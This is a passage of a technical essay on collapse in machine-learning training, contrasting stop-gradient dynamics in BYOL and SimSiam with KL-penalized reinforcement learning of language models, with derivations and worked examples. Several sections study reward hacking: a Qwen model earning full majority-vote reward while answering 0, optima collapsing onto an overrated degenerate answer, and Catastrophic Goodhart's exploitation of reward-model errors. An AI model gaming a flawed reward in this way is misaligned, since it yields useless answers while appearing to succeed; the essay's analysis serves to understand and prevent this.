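# Protection from collapse by a KL-regularized optimum and by training dynamics

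## What is collapse, and in what two ways can training be kept from it?

In machine learning, collapse happens when training ends in a degenerate solution, a model that scores well on its training signal while ignoring its input. An image network that outputs the same numbers for every photograph has collapsed, and so has a language model that gives the same answer to every question. The risk comes mainly with training signals that need no labels. When there are labels, a model that ignores its input gets most examples wrong, because the correct outputs don't depend on the model. A label-free signal usually measures agreement among the model's own outputs, so the model can reach perfect agreement by giving the same output every time.

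Researchers in two fields have dealt with collapse differently. In computer vision, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub et al., 2020) introduced BYOL, and *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) simplified it to SimSiam. In both methods, a collapsed network still has the lowest possible loss, but the training procedure leads to a different network. People who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning have often subtracted from the reward a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model, and that penalty changes which model is best. This difference determines whether either protection lasts when training runs longer or the optimizer improves.

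### Matching two views of an image

An embedding is the list of numbers (a vector) that a network computes from an input. If training goes well, similar inputs get similar vectors. Self-supervised methods such as BYOL learn embeddings without labels. BYOL makes two altered copies of each image, called augmented views, by cropping a random patch, resizing it, and randomly flipping, recolouring and blurring it. A network called the encoder turns each view into an embedding, and the loss falls as the embedding of one view better predicts the embedding of the other. Two views of a photograph of a dog both show the dog but differ in framing and tint, so an embedding that stays similar across views should record the dog.

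SimSiam measures the match by negative cosine similarity,

$$\mathcal{D}(p_1, z_2) = -\frac{p_1}{\|p_1\|}\cdot\frac{z_2}{\|z_2\|},$$

where $z_2$ is the embedding of the second view and $p_1$ is the output of a small extra network, the predictor, applied to the embedding of the first. The lowest possible value is −1, which means that the two vectors point the same way. Now let the encoder output one fixed vector for every image. The predictor has only to copy that vector, and the loss is −1 on every pair. Grill and colleagues make the same point: a constant representation always predicts itself. An encoder that gave each image its own vector and ignored only the augmentation would also score −1, so collapse ties for the best score and does not win outright. But the constant encoder is much easier to find. When Chen and He trained SimSiam without its stop-gradient, the loss quickly dropped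 to −1 and the outputs became constant.

A stop-gradient tells the training software to treat a computed quantity as a constant when it takes gradients. SimSiam applies one to $z_2$. A single number is enough to show how much this can change. Let the embedding be one weight $w$, and let the predictor simply halve its input. The squared error is $(w/2 - w)^2 = w^2/4$. Its true gradient is $w/2$, so gradient descent shrinks $w$ toward zero, the collapsed value. If the target $w$ counts as a constant, only the prediction contributes a derivative, the gradient becomes $w/2 - w = -w/2$, and the same descent step makes $w$ larger. The loss is the same number in both calculations. At $w = 0$ both gradients vanish, so the collapsed point is still a resting point, but under the stop-gradient rule any small disturbance grows. (In BYOL and SimSiam training adjusts the predictor too, which makes the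 analysis a good deal harder.)

BYOL also has an EMA target. This is a second copy of the encoder that supplies the embeddings to predict, and its weights $\xi$ are an exponential moving average of the trained weights $\theta$. After each training step,

$$\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

The target receives no gradient. At the start of training $\tau$ is 0.996, so the target moves 0.4% of the way toward the trained network at each step.

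### Rewarding agreement in a language model

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. A language model is a policy where the situation is the prompt $x$ and the actions are the successive tokens, so a whole response $y$ has probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. A reward is a number assigned to a response, and training shifts probability toward responses with higher reward.

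The natural reward for a mathematics problem is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but assigning it requires knowing the answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a reward that doesn't require this. For each prompt they sampled 32 responses, treated the most frequent final answer as correct, and gave reward 1 to every response that matched it. If 20 of the 32 responses end in "12", the average reward is 20/32, or 0.625. If all 32 end in "0", it is 1. A policy that answered every question correctly and with certainty would also average 1, so here too the two policies tie. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving an identical response to every prompt is an optimal policy for this reward.

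Collapse happens in actual training runs. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on science questions with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, the model calculated that a sucrose solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On an unrelated question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward of 1.0 because all the sampled responses to each question gave the same final answer. Other label-free rewards use the model's confidence or the entropy of its outputs (how widely its probability spreads). *The Race Is Decided Early!*, a 2026 paper on majority-vote training, describes all these rewards as reinforcing what the model already tends to produce.

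The penalty that practitioners have set against such drift uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and the penalty measures how far the trained policy has moved from it. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives a family of results from little more than that fact.

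Suppose a question has two possible answers, "12" and "0", and the reference gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that gives each answer probability 0.5 has a KL divergence from the reference of 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), about 0.51 in natural logarithms. (Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.37, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.) A policy that always answers "12" has a divergence of log(1/0.9), about 0.11, and one that always answers "0" has a divergence of log(1/0.1), about 2.30.

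The KL penalty is this divergence times a coefficient, beta. Both fully certain policies get a majority-vote reward of 1. With beta at 0.1, the penalty reduces this to 0.99 for the first and 0.77 for the second. So the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the answer the reference already made more likely, whether or not that answer is correct. For a real model, the sum runs over all possible responses, which are far too many to list. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training describes the usual estimate, which samples responses from the policy, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the difference.

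### Changing the best solution, or changing where training goes

A KL penalty prevents collapse through the optimum, because some non-collapsed solution scores higher under the objective than the collapsed one. Dymetman proves that, for any fixed reward, exactly one policy maximizes the reward minus the penalty. It is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by beta, the penalty's weight. BYOL and SimSiam prevent collapse through the training dynamics. The collapsed solution still has a perfect score, but the update rule does not lead to it.

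Image methods can have either kind of protection. Contrastive ones, such as SimCLR, are protected by the optimum, without a KL divergence. They add pairs of different images and raise the loss when their embeddings lie close together, so a constant encoder no longer has the lowest loss.

A loss in one variable shows the difference. Take

$$L(w) = \tfrac14 w^4 - \tfrac53 w^3 + 3w^2, \qquad L'(w) = w(w-2)(w-3).$$

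The loss has a minimum of 0 at $w=0$ and a shallower minimum of 2.25 at $w=3$. A ridge at $w=2$, where the loss is 2.67, separates them. Here $w=0$ represents collapse. Gradient descent with small steps ends at 0 if it starts at 1.9, and at 3 if it starts at 2.1. A stable solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it, and the ridge is the boundary between the two basins.

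For the same loss, where a run ends depends on the update rule as well as the starting point. At $w=4$ the slope is 8. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves $w$ to 3.2, and the run settles at 3. With a step size of 0.3, the first step moves $w$ to 1.6, beyond the ridge, and the run ends in collapse.

Adding a penalty $(w-3)^2$ for departing from an anchor at 3 raises the total at $w=0$ to 9, leaves the total at $w=3$ at 2.25, and changes the slope to $(w-3)(w^2-2w+2)$. The second factor is always positive, so the only minimum is at 3, and gradient descent with small steps reaches it from any starting point. This result depends on the weight of the penalty. At a weight of 0.2, the lowest point is near $w = 0.23$, with a total of about 1.67, so the best solution is again close to collapse. At a weight of 0.3, the best solution is back at 3, but there is a second minimum near 0.37, and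 a run that starts on the left still ends there. Making a good solution optimal therefore does not guarantee that training finds it. The example also places the anchor at the good solution by assumption.

The point $w=3$ is a local minimum of the loss, so gradient descent would stay there. The points where BYOL and SimSiam come to rest under stop-gradient training need not be minima, and descent along the true gradient would generally move away from them. *Barlow Twins* (2021), the paper on a rival image method, had already remarked that these methods do not optimize an overall objective, and Grill and colleagues had conjectured the same about BYOL. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, proved for squared error under mild conditions that the stop-gradient and EMA updates are not, in general, the gradient of any smooth function.

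### What a "stronger optimizer" could be

The phrase can simply mean more steps of the same update rule. In the one-variable example, a run that starts at 2.1 and takes small steps keeps getting closer to 3, however long it lasts. Real training computes its gradients from small random batches, and that noise could carry a run over a ridge, so a longer run has more chances to collapse. We would need experiments to find out how often this happens.

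A better optimizer can also mean one that comes closer to the optimum of the stated objective. An exhaustive search over $w$ returns 0 for the original loss and 3 for the loss with the full penalty. Protection by the dynamics therefore relies on the optimizer being limited to following local slopes from a particular start. Protection by the optimum needs no such limit, and a better optimizer should make it more dependable, provided the optimum is a good solution.

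It can also mean taking gradients through quantities that the method treats as constants. This reverses the direction of the update in the halving example, and Chen and He took gradients this way when they removed the stop-gradient. Ponce and colleagues show that when the encoder and predictor are both linear, minimizing the original loss in this way always leads to collapse. Such an optimizer may be no more powerful than ordinary gradient descent, but it differentiates the whole expression. In the language-model case, the constant is the reference policy. If training could change the reference too, the policy and reference could drift together to one fixed answer while the divergence between them stayed at zero. The optimum therefore protects against collapse only while something the optimizer can't change keeps the reference fixed.

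### Three failures with one name

The image literature distinguishes two degrees of collapse. In full collapse (often called "complete collapse"), every input gets the same embedding. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings still vary, but only along a few directions. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) separated the two, linking full collapse to vanishing variance and dimensional collapse to strong correlation between coordinates. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (2022) treats full collapse as the extreme case, in which the embeddings don't vary in any direction.

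Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) measured partial collapse in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*. They computed the covariance matrix of the embeddings over a validation set and then its singular values, which give the amount of variation along each independent direction and are zero where a direction has been lost. Their SimCLR model, with 128-dimensional embeddings, had several singular values of zero, so an objective that rules out full collapse, as contrastive training does, can still allow partial collapse.

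Checking each coordinate separately can miss collapse. If the second coordinate is always twice the first, both vary, but together they carry no more information than one of them alone. Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, note that the per-coordinate standard deviation, which Chen and He had used to show that SimSiam does not collapse, misses this case. In small SimSiam networks trained on 5% or more of the ImageNet photographs, roughly the last 80 of 512 singular values fell to zero.

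Mode collapse, a term from the language-model literature, is a different failure, in which a policy puts nearly all its probability on one or a few outputs for a given prompt. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that training on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of each prompt's most likely answer to 1. That answer can differ between prompts, and if the answers are right, the policy has lost variety but has not collapsed in the sense of ignoring its input. The remedies differ too. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when the model cannot represent the exact optimum, a small beta will produce mode collapse even with a KL penalty.

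Collapse can also occur while the text stays varied. After their runs broke down, Shafayat and colleagues found that the model produced essentially random tokens and then gave the same final answer to almost every question. That model would have scored as diverse on a measure of variety over the whole response.

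## What is the best policy under a KL penalty, and can it be collapsed itself?

A KL-regularized optimum can protect against collapse only if it is not collapsed itself. When the reward is fixed and the reference policy is frozen, a few lines of algebra give the formula for the best policy and the amount by which any other policy falls short of it. We can use the formula to work out when the best policy is collapsed.

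### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Each response $y$ has a reward $r(y)$ and a reference probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. The score of a policy $\pi$ is its average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y) = \beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the two sums become one:

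$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence with a minus sign in front, except that the weights $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, the normalizer $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

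In terms of $\pi^*$ the score is

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second lowers the score unless $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique KL-regularized optimum, and its score is $\beta\log Z$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains the same proof. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call $\pi^*$ a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists were using it by 2007. Dymetman writes that researchers on language-model fine-tuning largely rediscovered it.

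Moving terms around gives the shortfall of any policy from the maximum:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lists this identity as a standard fact. We can check it on the earlier two-answer question, with reference probabilities of 0.9 for "12" and 0.1 for "0". Let the reward be 1 for "12" and 0 for "0", and set beta to 0.5. The weights are $0.9e^2 \approx 6.65$ and 0.1, so the optimum answers "12" with probability 0.985 and scores $0.5\log 6.75 \approx 0.955$. The reference has no penalty and scores 0.9, which is 0.055 below the optimum. This gap equals beta times the reference's KL divergence from the optimum, $0.5 \times 0.110$. A policy that always answers "12" scores 0.947, slightly less than the optimum, because moving the last 1.5% of probability to "12" increases the penalty more than the reward.

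Better optimization helps because, by the identity, any change that raises the score lowers the policy's divergence from $\pi^*$ by exactly the gain divided by beta. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) state the same relation for gradients, where the gradient of the score is minus beta times the gradient of the divergence from $\pi^*$. They conclude that training on this objective amounts to fitting one distribution to another.

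How closely a high-scoring policy must match the optimum depends on beta. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions with divergence $D$ give any event differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. With beta at 0.1, a policy within 0.001 of the maximum score has a divergence of at most 0.01 from the optimum, so its probabilities are within about 0.07 of the optimum's. With beta at 0.001, the same shortfall allows a divergence of 1 and differences of up to about 0.7. So when beta is small, a nearly perfect score is weak evidence that the policy resembles the optimum.

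The optimum carries over to language models, which pick a response one token at a time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* defines the value of a partial response as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over completions sampled from the reference. The optimal probability of the next token is its reference probability times $e^{\text{value}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where the value is that of the partial response with the token added. A language model can therefore represent $\pi^*$ exactly, at least in principle. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shortfall identity to problems with many steps, where the shortfall is $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences at each step (with later steps discounted), averaged over the situations the policy reaches. A policy can therefore behave badly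 in a situation it almost never reaches and lose almost no score.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula applies only if the reward and the reference stay fixed while the policy changes. A majority-vote reward depends on the policy's own answers, so it changes with the policy, and the formula does not apply to it without modification.

The policy also has to be free to take any value at each prompt. The full objective is an average over prompts, and if the policy at one prompt doesn't restrict the policy at another, each prompt is a separate problem with its own optimum. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so it doesn't have this freedom. The identity still holds for every policy the network can produce, but the best of these is the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$, and several may tie. In an extreme case, a network that can't read the prompt has to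 use one distribution of answers for all prompts, so even its best policy ignores the input at every beta.

Even a milder restriction can reduce variety. GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, using the same direction of KL divergence, and the curve covered only one peak. A flexible distribution, with a separate probability for each outcome, covered both.

Freedom to choose the probabilities also doesn't make training easy. $J$ is concave in the probabilities, so it has no second peak there where a run could get stuck, but it may have many peaks as a function of a network's weights. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) caution that, in their own KL-penalized training, an equilibrium among policies need not correspond to a single setting of the weights, and gradient training need not find it.

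Finally, $Z$ has to be finite. Dymetman notes that this is automatic when there are finitely many outputs or when the reward has an upper limit. Otherwise, $Z$ can be infinite. Suppose the responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and response $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ under the reference and a reward of $n$. A policy that always gives response $n$ has a KL penalty of $\beta n\log 2$, so its score is $n(1-\beta\log 2)$. If $\beta$ is below $1/\log 2 \approx 1.44$, this score grows without limit as $n$ grows, so there is no best policy.

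### How far the optimum can move from the reference

Many rewards, including those for correct answers, lie between 0 and 1. Then $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$ for every response. $Z$ is an average of these factors under the reference, so it lies in the same range. The ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

is therefore at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ and at most $e^{1/\beta}$. No response becomes more likely or less likely by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

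The KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most $1/\beta$. A second argument gives the same limit for many other policies. The reference pays no penalty, so its score is its average reward. If a policy scores at least as well, its penalty can't exceed what it has gained in average reward, and that gain is at most 1. Hence

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le 1.$$

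This covers every policy along a training run that starts at the reference, provided that the score has not dropped below its starting value.

These limits weaken rapidly as beta falls. At a beta of 0.1, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000, so a response with a reference probability of one in a million can rise to about 2% at most. At 0.04 the factor is about $7\times10^{10}$, and at 0.02 it is about $5\times10^{21}$. At either value, the limit no longer restricts a one-in-a-million response, because the maximum it allows is above 1. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a beta of 0.001 as common, and at that value the factor has more than 430 digits.

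### A degenerate answer with one chance in a million

Suppose a flaw in the reward gives the full reward of 1 to a degenerate answer that the reference produces once in a million samples. A good answer has a reference probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.6, and all other answers get a reward of 0. The optimum depends on beta as follows.

| Beta | Degenerate answer | Good answer | All other answers |
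|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009% | 99.83% | 0.17% |
| 0.04 | 3.5% | 96.5% | under 0.001% |
| 0.02 | 99.88% | 0.12% | under 0.001% |

Comparing two deterministic policies explains the pattern. A policy that always gives the degenerate answer has a divergence of $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$ from the reference, and one that always gives the good answer has a divergence of $\log(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$. At a beta of 0.1, the degenerate policy scores $1 - 1.38 = -0.38$ and the good one scores $0.6 - 0.05 = 0.55$. At 0.04, they score 0.45 and 0.58. At 0.02, the degenerate policy scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.59.

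The two answers are equally likely under the optimum when $10^{-6}e^{1/\beta} = 0.6\,e^{0.6/\beta}$, which gives

$$\beta = \frac{1 - 0.6}{\log(0.6/10^{-6})} = \frac{0.4}{13.3} \approx 0.030.$$

The optimal policy's probability of giving the degenerate answer jumps from 3.5% at a beta of 0.04 to 94% at 0.025. If that answer earns the full reward on every prompt, the optimal policy at 0.02 gives it almost every time, whatever the prompt, which is full collapse. The shortfall identity still holds, so a better optimizer brings the trained policy closer to this collapsed optimum.

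GX-Chen and colleagues derive the general rule that two responses are equally likely under the optimum when the difference in their rewards equals beta times the difference in their log reference probabilities. They tested it on a small problem with two high-reward regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. The rule predicts that the favoured region changes at a beta of 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the region with the higher reference probability at a beta of 0.15 and the one with the higher reward at 0.10.

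When two responses have the same reward, beta has no effect on their relative probability. Under the optimum their ratio is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

If the good answer in the example also earned 1, it would stay 600,000 times as likely as the degenerate one at every beta. So if collapse only ties for the best score under a fixed reward, the optimum won't collapse unless the reference already favors collapse. The optimum can collapse when the reward for a degenerate answer is strictly above the reward for the good ones. At a beta of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.4 outweighs any ratio of reference probabilities up to about $10^{173}$.

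The same arithmetic applies to a group of responses with equal reward, using the sum of their reference probabilities. Shafayat and colleagues described a collapsed model that wrote random tokens and then a fixed answer. Any one such text would be extremely unlikely under the starting model. But a reward that checks only the final answer is the same for every text that ends in that answer, so the relevant number is the total probability of all those texts, which can be far from negligible.

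The direction of the divergence matters too. Suppose that the penalty is $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two distributions swapped. This is the forward KL divergence, and the usual penalty uses the reverse one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number just large enough to make the probabilities sum to 1. In the one-in-a-million example with beta at 0.1, the good answer gets 15%, the others get 4%, and the degenerate answer gets the remaining 81%. With the usual penalty it got 0.009%. A forward penalty is large when the policy neglects something the reference often does, and it costs very little to add something the reference almost never does. GX-Chen and colleagues, citing an analysis by Tang and Munos, write that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning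 algorithm for language models, may have estimated the forward divergence by accident. If so, a run that nominally has a KL penalty may lack the limits derived above.

### Full support against concentration

Juneja and colleagues argue that a KL penalty rules out mode collapse. They trained one language model to insert errors into mathematical solutions and another to detect them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus on both. In an appendix they prove that if the reference has full support, meaning it gives every possible outcome a probability above zero, then so does the optimum. The proof takes one line, since a positive number times an exponential is positive. They conclude, in a corollary titled "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", that the error-inserting model can't collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

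The theorem is correct, and its condition holds for ordinary language models, which give every token some probability. But the theorem only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. In the example at a beta of 0.02, the optimum has full support, yet the good answer turns up about once in 800 samples, so users would not call the model diverse. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward actions as the penalty weight goes to zero.

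Reweighting also can't add new responses, because a response with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability after reweighting, at every beta. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, found that a training method whose target is a frozen reference reweighted by an exponential can only preserve or reweight modes already present in the reference. So if the reference has collapsed, a KL penalty tends to keep the policy collapsed.

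GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum itself can lack variety. They call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability, a much stronger requirement than full support. The optimum fails to meet this requirement in two common situations.

A small beta magnifies slight differences in reward exponentially. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, a beta of 0.001 makes the better one $e^{100}$ times as likely, a factor of more than $10^{43}$. When all correct answers earn the same reward, as in mathematics, the optimum keeps whatever imbalance the reference had among them, and lowering beta does not correct it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes, in the abstract of its 2026 conference version, that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm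 optimizes it.

The algebra behind both points is sound, but the equal-reward case supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. If the reference gives two correct answers 60% and 40% of the probability, the optimum keeps the same ratio between them, so it has not collapsed. When rewards are equal, the optimum is concentrated only if the reference strongly favours one correct answer over the others.

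In one of their experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of betas and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary KL-penalized runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. But the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that settles on 2 has therefore moved away from the optimum, and a run that settles on 1 is more collapsed than the optimum unless the starting model hardly ever produced a 2. These runs are good evidence that diversity disappears in practice, but weaker evidence that the optimum is the cause.

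Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that fits those runs better. They studied gradient ascent on average reward for a policy that simply chooses among outcomes with probabilities $p_i$. An outcome's advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average. They showed that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

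If two outcomes have equal positive advantages, the more likely one gets the larger push, so a small initial lead grows. With few samples, chance could give either outcome that lead. Sinha and colleagues hold that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. But their equation describes the reward term alone, so they overstate its scope when they say it holds regardless of KL regularization. With the penalty included, the score has a unique maximum with full support, so an unconstrained policy need not collapse to a single outcome. Whether real training gets close to that maximum is an empirical question.

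Both groups propose a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues call theirs Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good reward and picks as anchor $z$ the response above the threshold that the reference makes most likely. Every other response above the threshold then gets a new reward,

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right).$$

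The extra term cancels the differences in the reference policy's probabilities for good responses, so all good responses are equally likely under the new optimum. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

In the integer task, many MARA runs produced 1s and 2s in nearly equal numbers and still learned the format. The gains elsewhere were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and scored it with a second reward model not used in training. MARA with the usual KL direction averaged 1.45, against 1.32 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.1. The number of distinct answers rose from 3.96 to 4.14, but variety in meaning fell slightly, from 0.193 to 0.186. In a drug-design task, MARA raised the number of unique high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 in one setting and from 1,098 to 1,235 in another. Broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed.

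Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome among the sampled responses. The resulting update leaves the policy unchanged when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the rescaled version covered all four.

Both remedies depend on an accurate reward. In the one-in-a-million example, MARA with a threshold of 0.5 would count the degenerate answer as good and make it as likely as the good answer under the optimum at every beta. Making probabilities proportional to reward would be worse, giving the degenerate answer 62.5% and the good one 37.5%. The reference gives familiar answers higher probability, which reduces variety but also limits the probability of a degenerate answer that the reward overrates.

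### Rewards without an upper limit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgments. The model's output usually has no fixed upper limit and contains errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty controls these errors. They wrote the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

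Their answer depends on how often the reference produces responses with extreme rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$e^{tx}\,\Pr(U > x) \to \infty \quad\text{as } x\to\infty, \text{ for every } t > 0,$$

which means that the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential. This connects directly to the finite normalizer. $Z$ is the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ under the reference, and that average is at least $e^{x/\beta}\Pr(U > x)$ for every $x$. With a heavy-tailed reward $Z$ is therefore infinite at every beta, and no best policy exists.

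Kwa and colleagues prove something stronger. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite mean, then for any target, however high, some policy has an average reward above it and a KL divergence from the reference as close to zero as one likes. They construct such a policy by raising the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. The average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. The cost is about

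$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(U > t)},$$

and for a heavy tail it shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

For example, suppose that rewards under the reference policy are at least 1 and exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Take $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$. The new policy gets a reward above 10,000 once in a thousand times, compared with once in a trillion for the reference. Its average reward rises by about 15, and its KL divergence is about 0.02. If $t$ is a million, the gain is the same, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 10 however large $t$ was.

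The theorem carries over to language models because adding a token to a text has a predictable result and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true utility is light-tailed, these policies can have unlimited reward while their utility is no better than the reference's. The policies haven't collapsed, since they behave like the reference almost all the time.

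The policies that Kwa and colleagues construct are one family of high-scoring policies among many, so actual training may not find them. With no optimum to approach, the result depends on the training dynamics. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, possibly along with utility. A heavy-tailed reward therefore removes the protection an optimum would provide, even though the KL penalty is still in the objective.

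For light-tailed errors, they prove that the optimum's utility grows without limit as beta goes to zero if the error is independent of the true utility, the utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, and the measured reward is continuous. Independence is a demanding condition. They describe a case in which the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies widely only for mediocre responses. Selecting for extreme rewards then selects mediocre responses with large errors, so the utility doesn't keep growing.

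They examined two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat with Starling only. The Pythia rewards and Starling's rewards for the written texts looked roughly normal, so both are light-tailed as far as the samples go. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous.

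Sampling gives little information about very rare texts, so they also searched for high-reward token sequences with an attack algorithm. The best sequence had a reward of only about 2.2 and a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is far less reward for a given KL divergence than the theorem describes.

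Kwa and colleagues point out most of the gaps in this evidence. Their search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that errors are light-tailed, and real errors are probably not independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has. A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit also has only finitely many outputs, so its reward has a maximum and an optimum exists. The theorem then applies only approximately, when the largest rewards are big enough to make such policies possible.

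A bounded reward avoids the heavy-tail problem, and the 0-or-1 rewards used for mathematics are already bounded. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping a naturally unbounded reward can introduce new errors. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would receive the same reward for any loss beyond the cap, however large. A cap also wouldn't help in the one-in-a-million example, where no reward exceeds 1 but the optimum still collapses once beta falls below 0.03.

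## Why do BYOL and SimSiam not collapse when collapse minimizes their loss?

BYOL and SimSiam have no frozen reference and no KL penalty, so the previous section's formula for the optimum doesn't apply to them. A constant embedding minimizes the loss in both methods, but training usually doesn't produce one. Experiments in 2020 showed which components are needed to avoid collapse. Explanations of why they are needed came later, and the most complete one covers only linear networks.

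### The two algorithms

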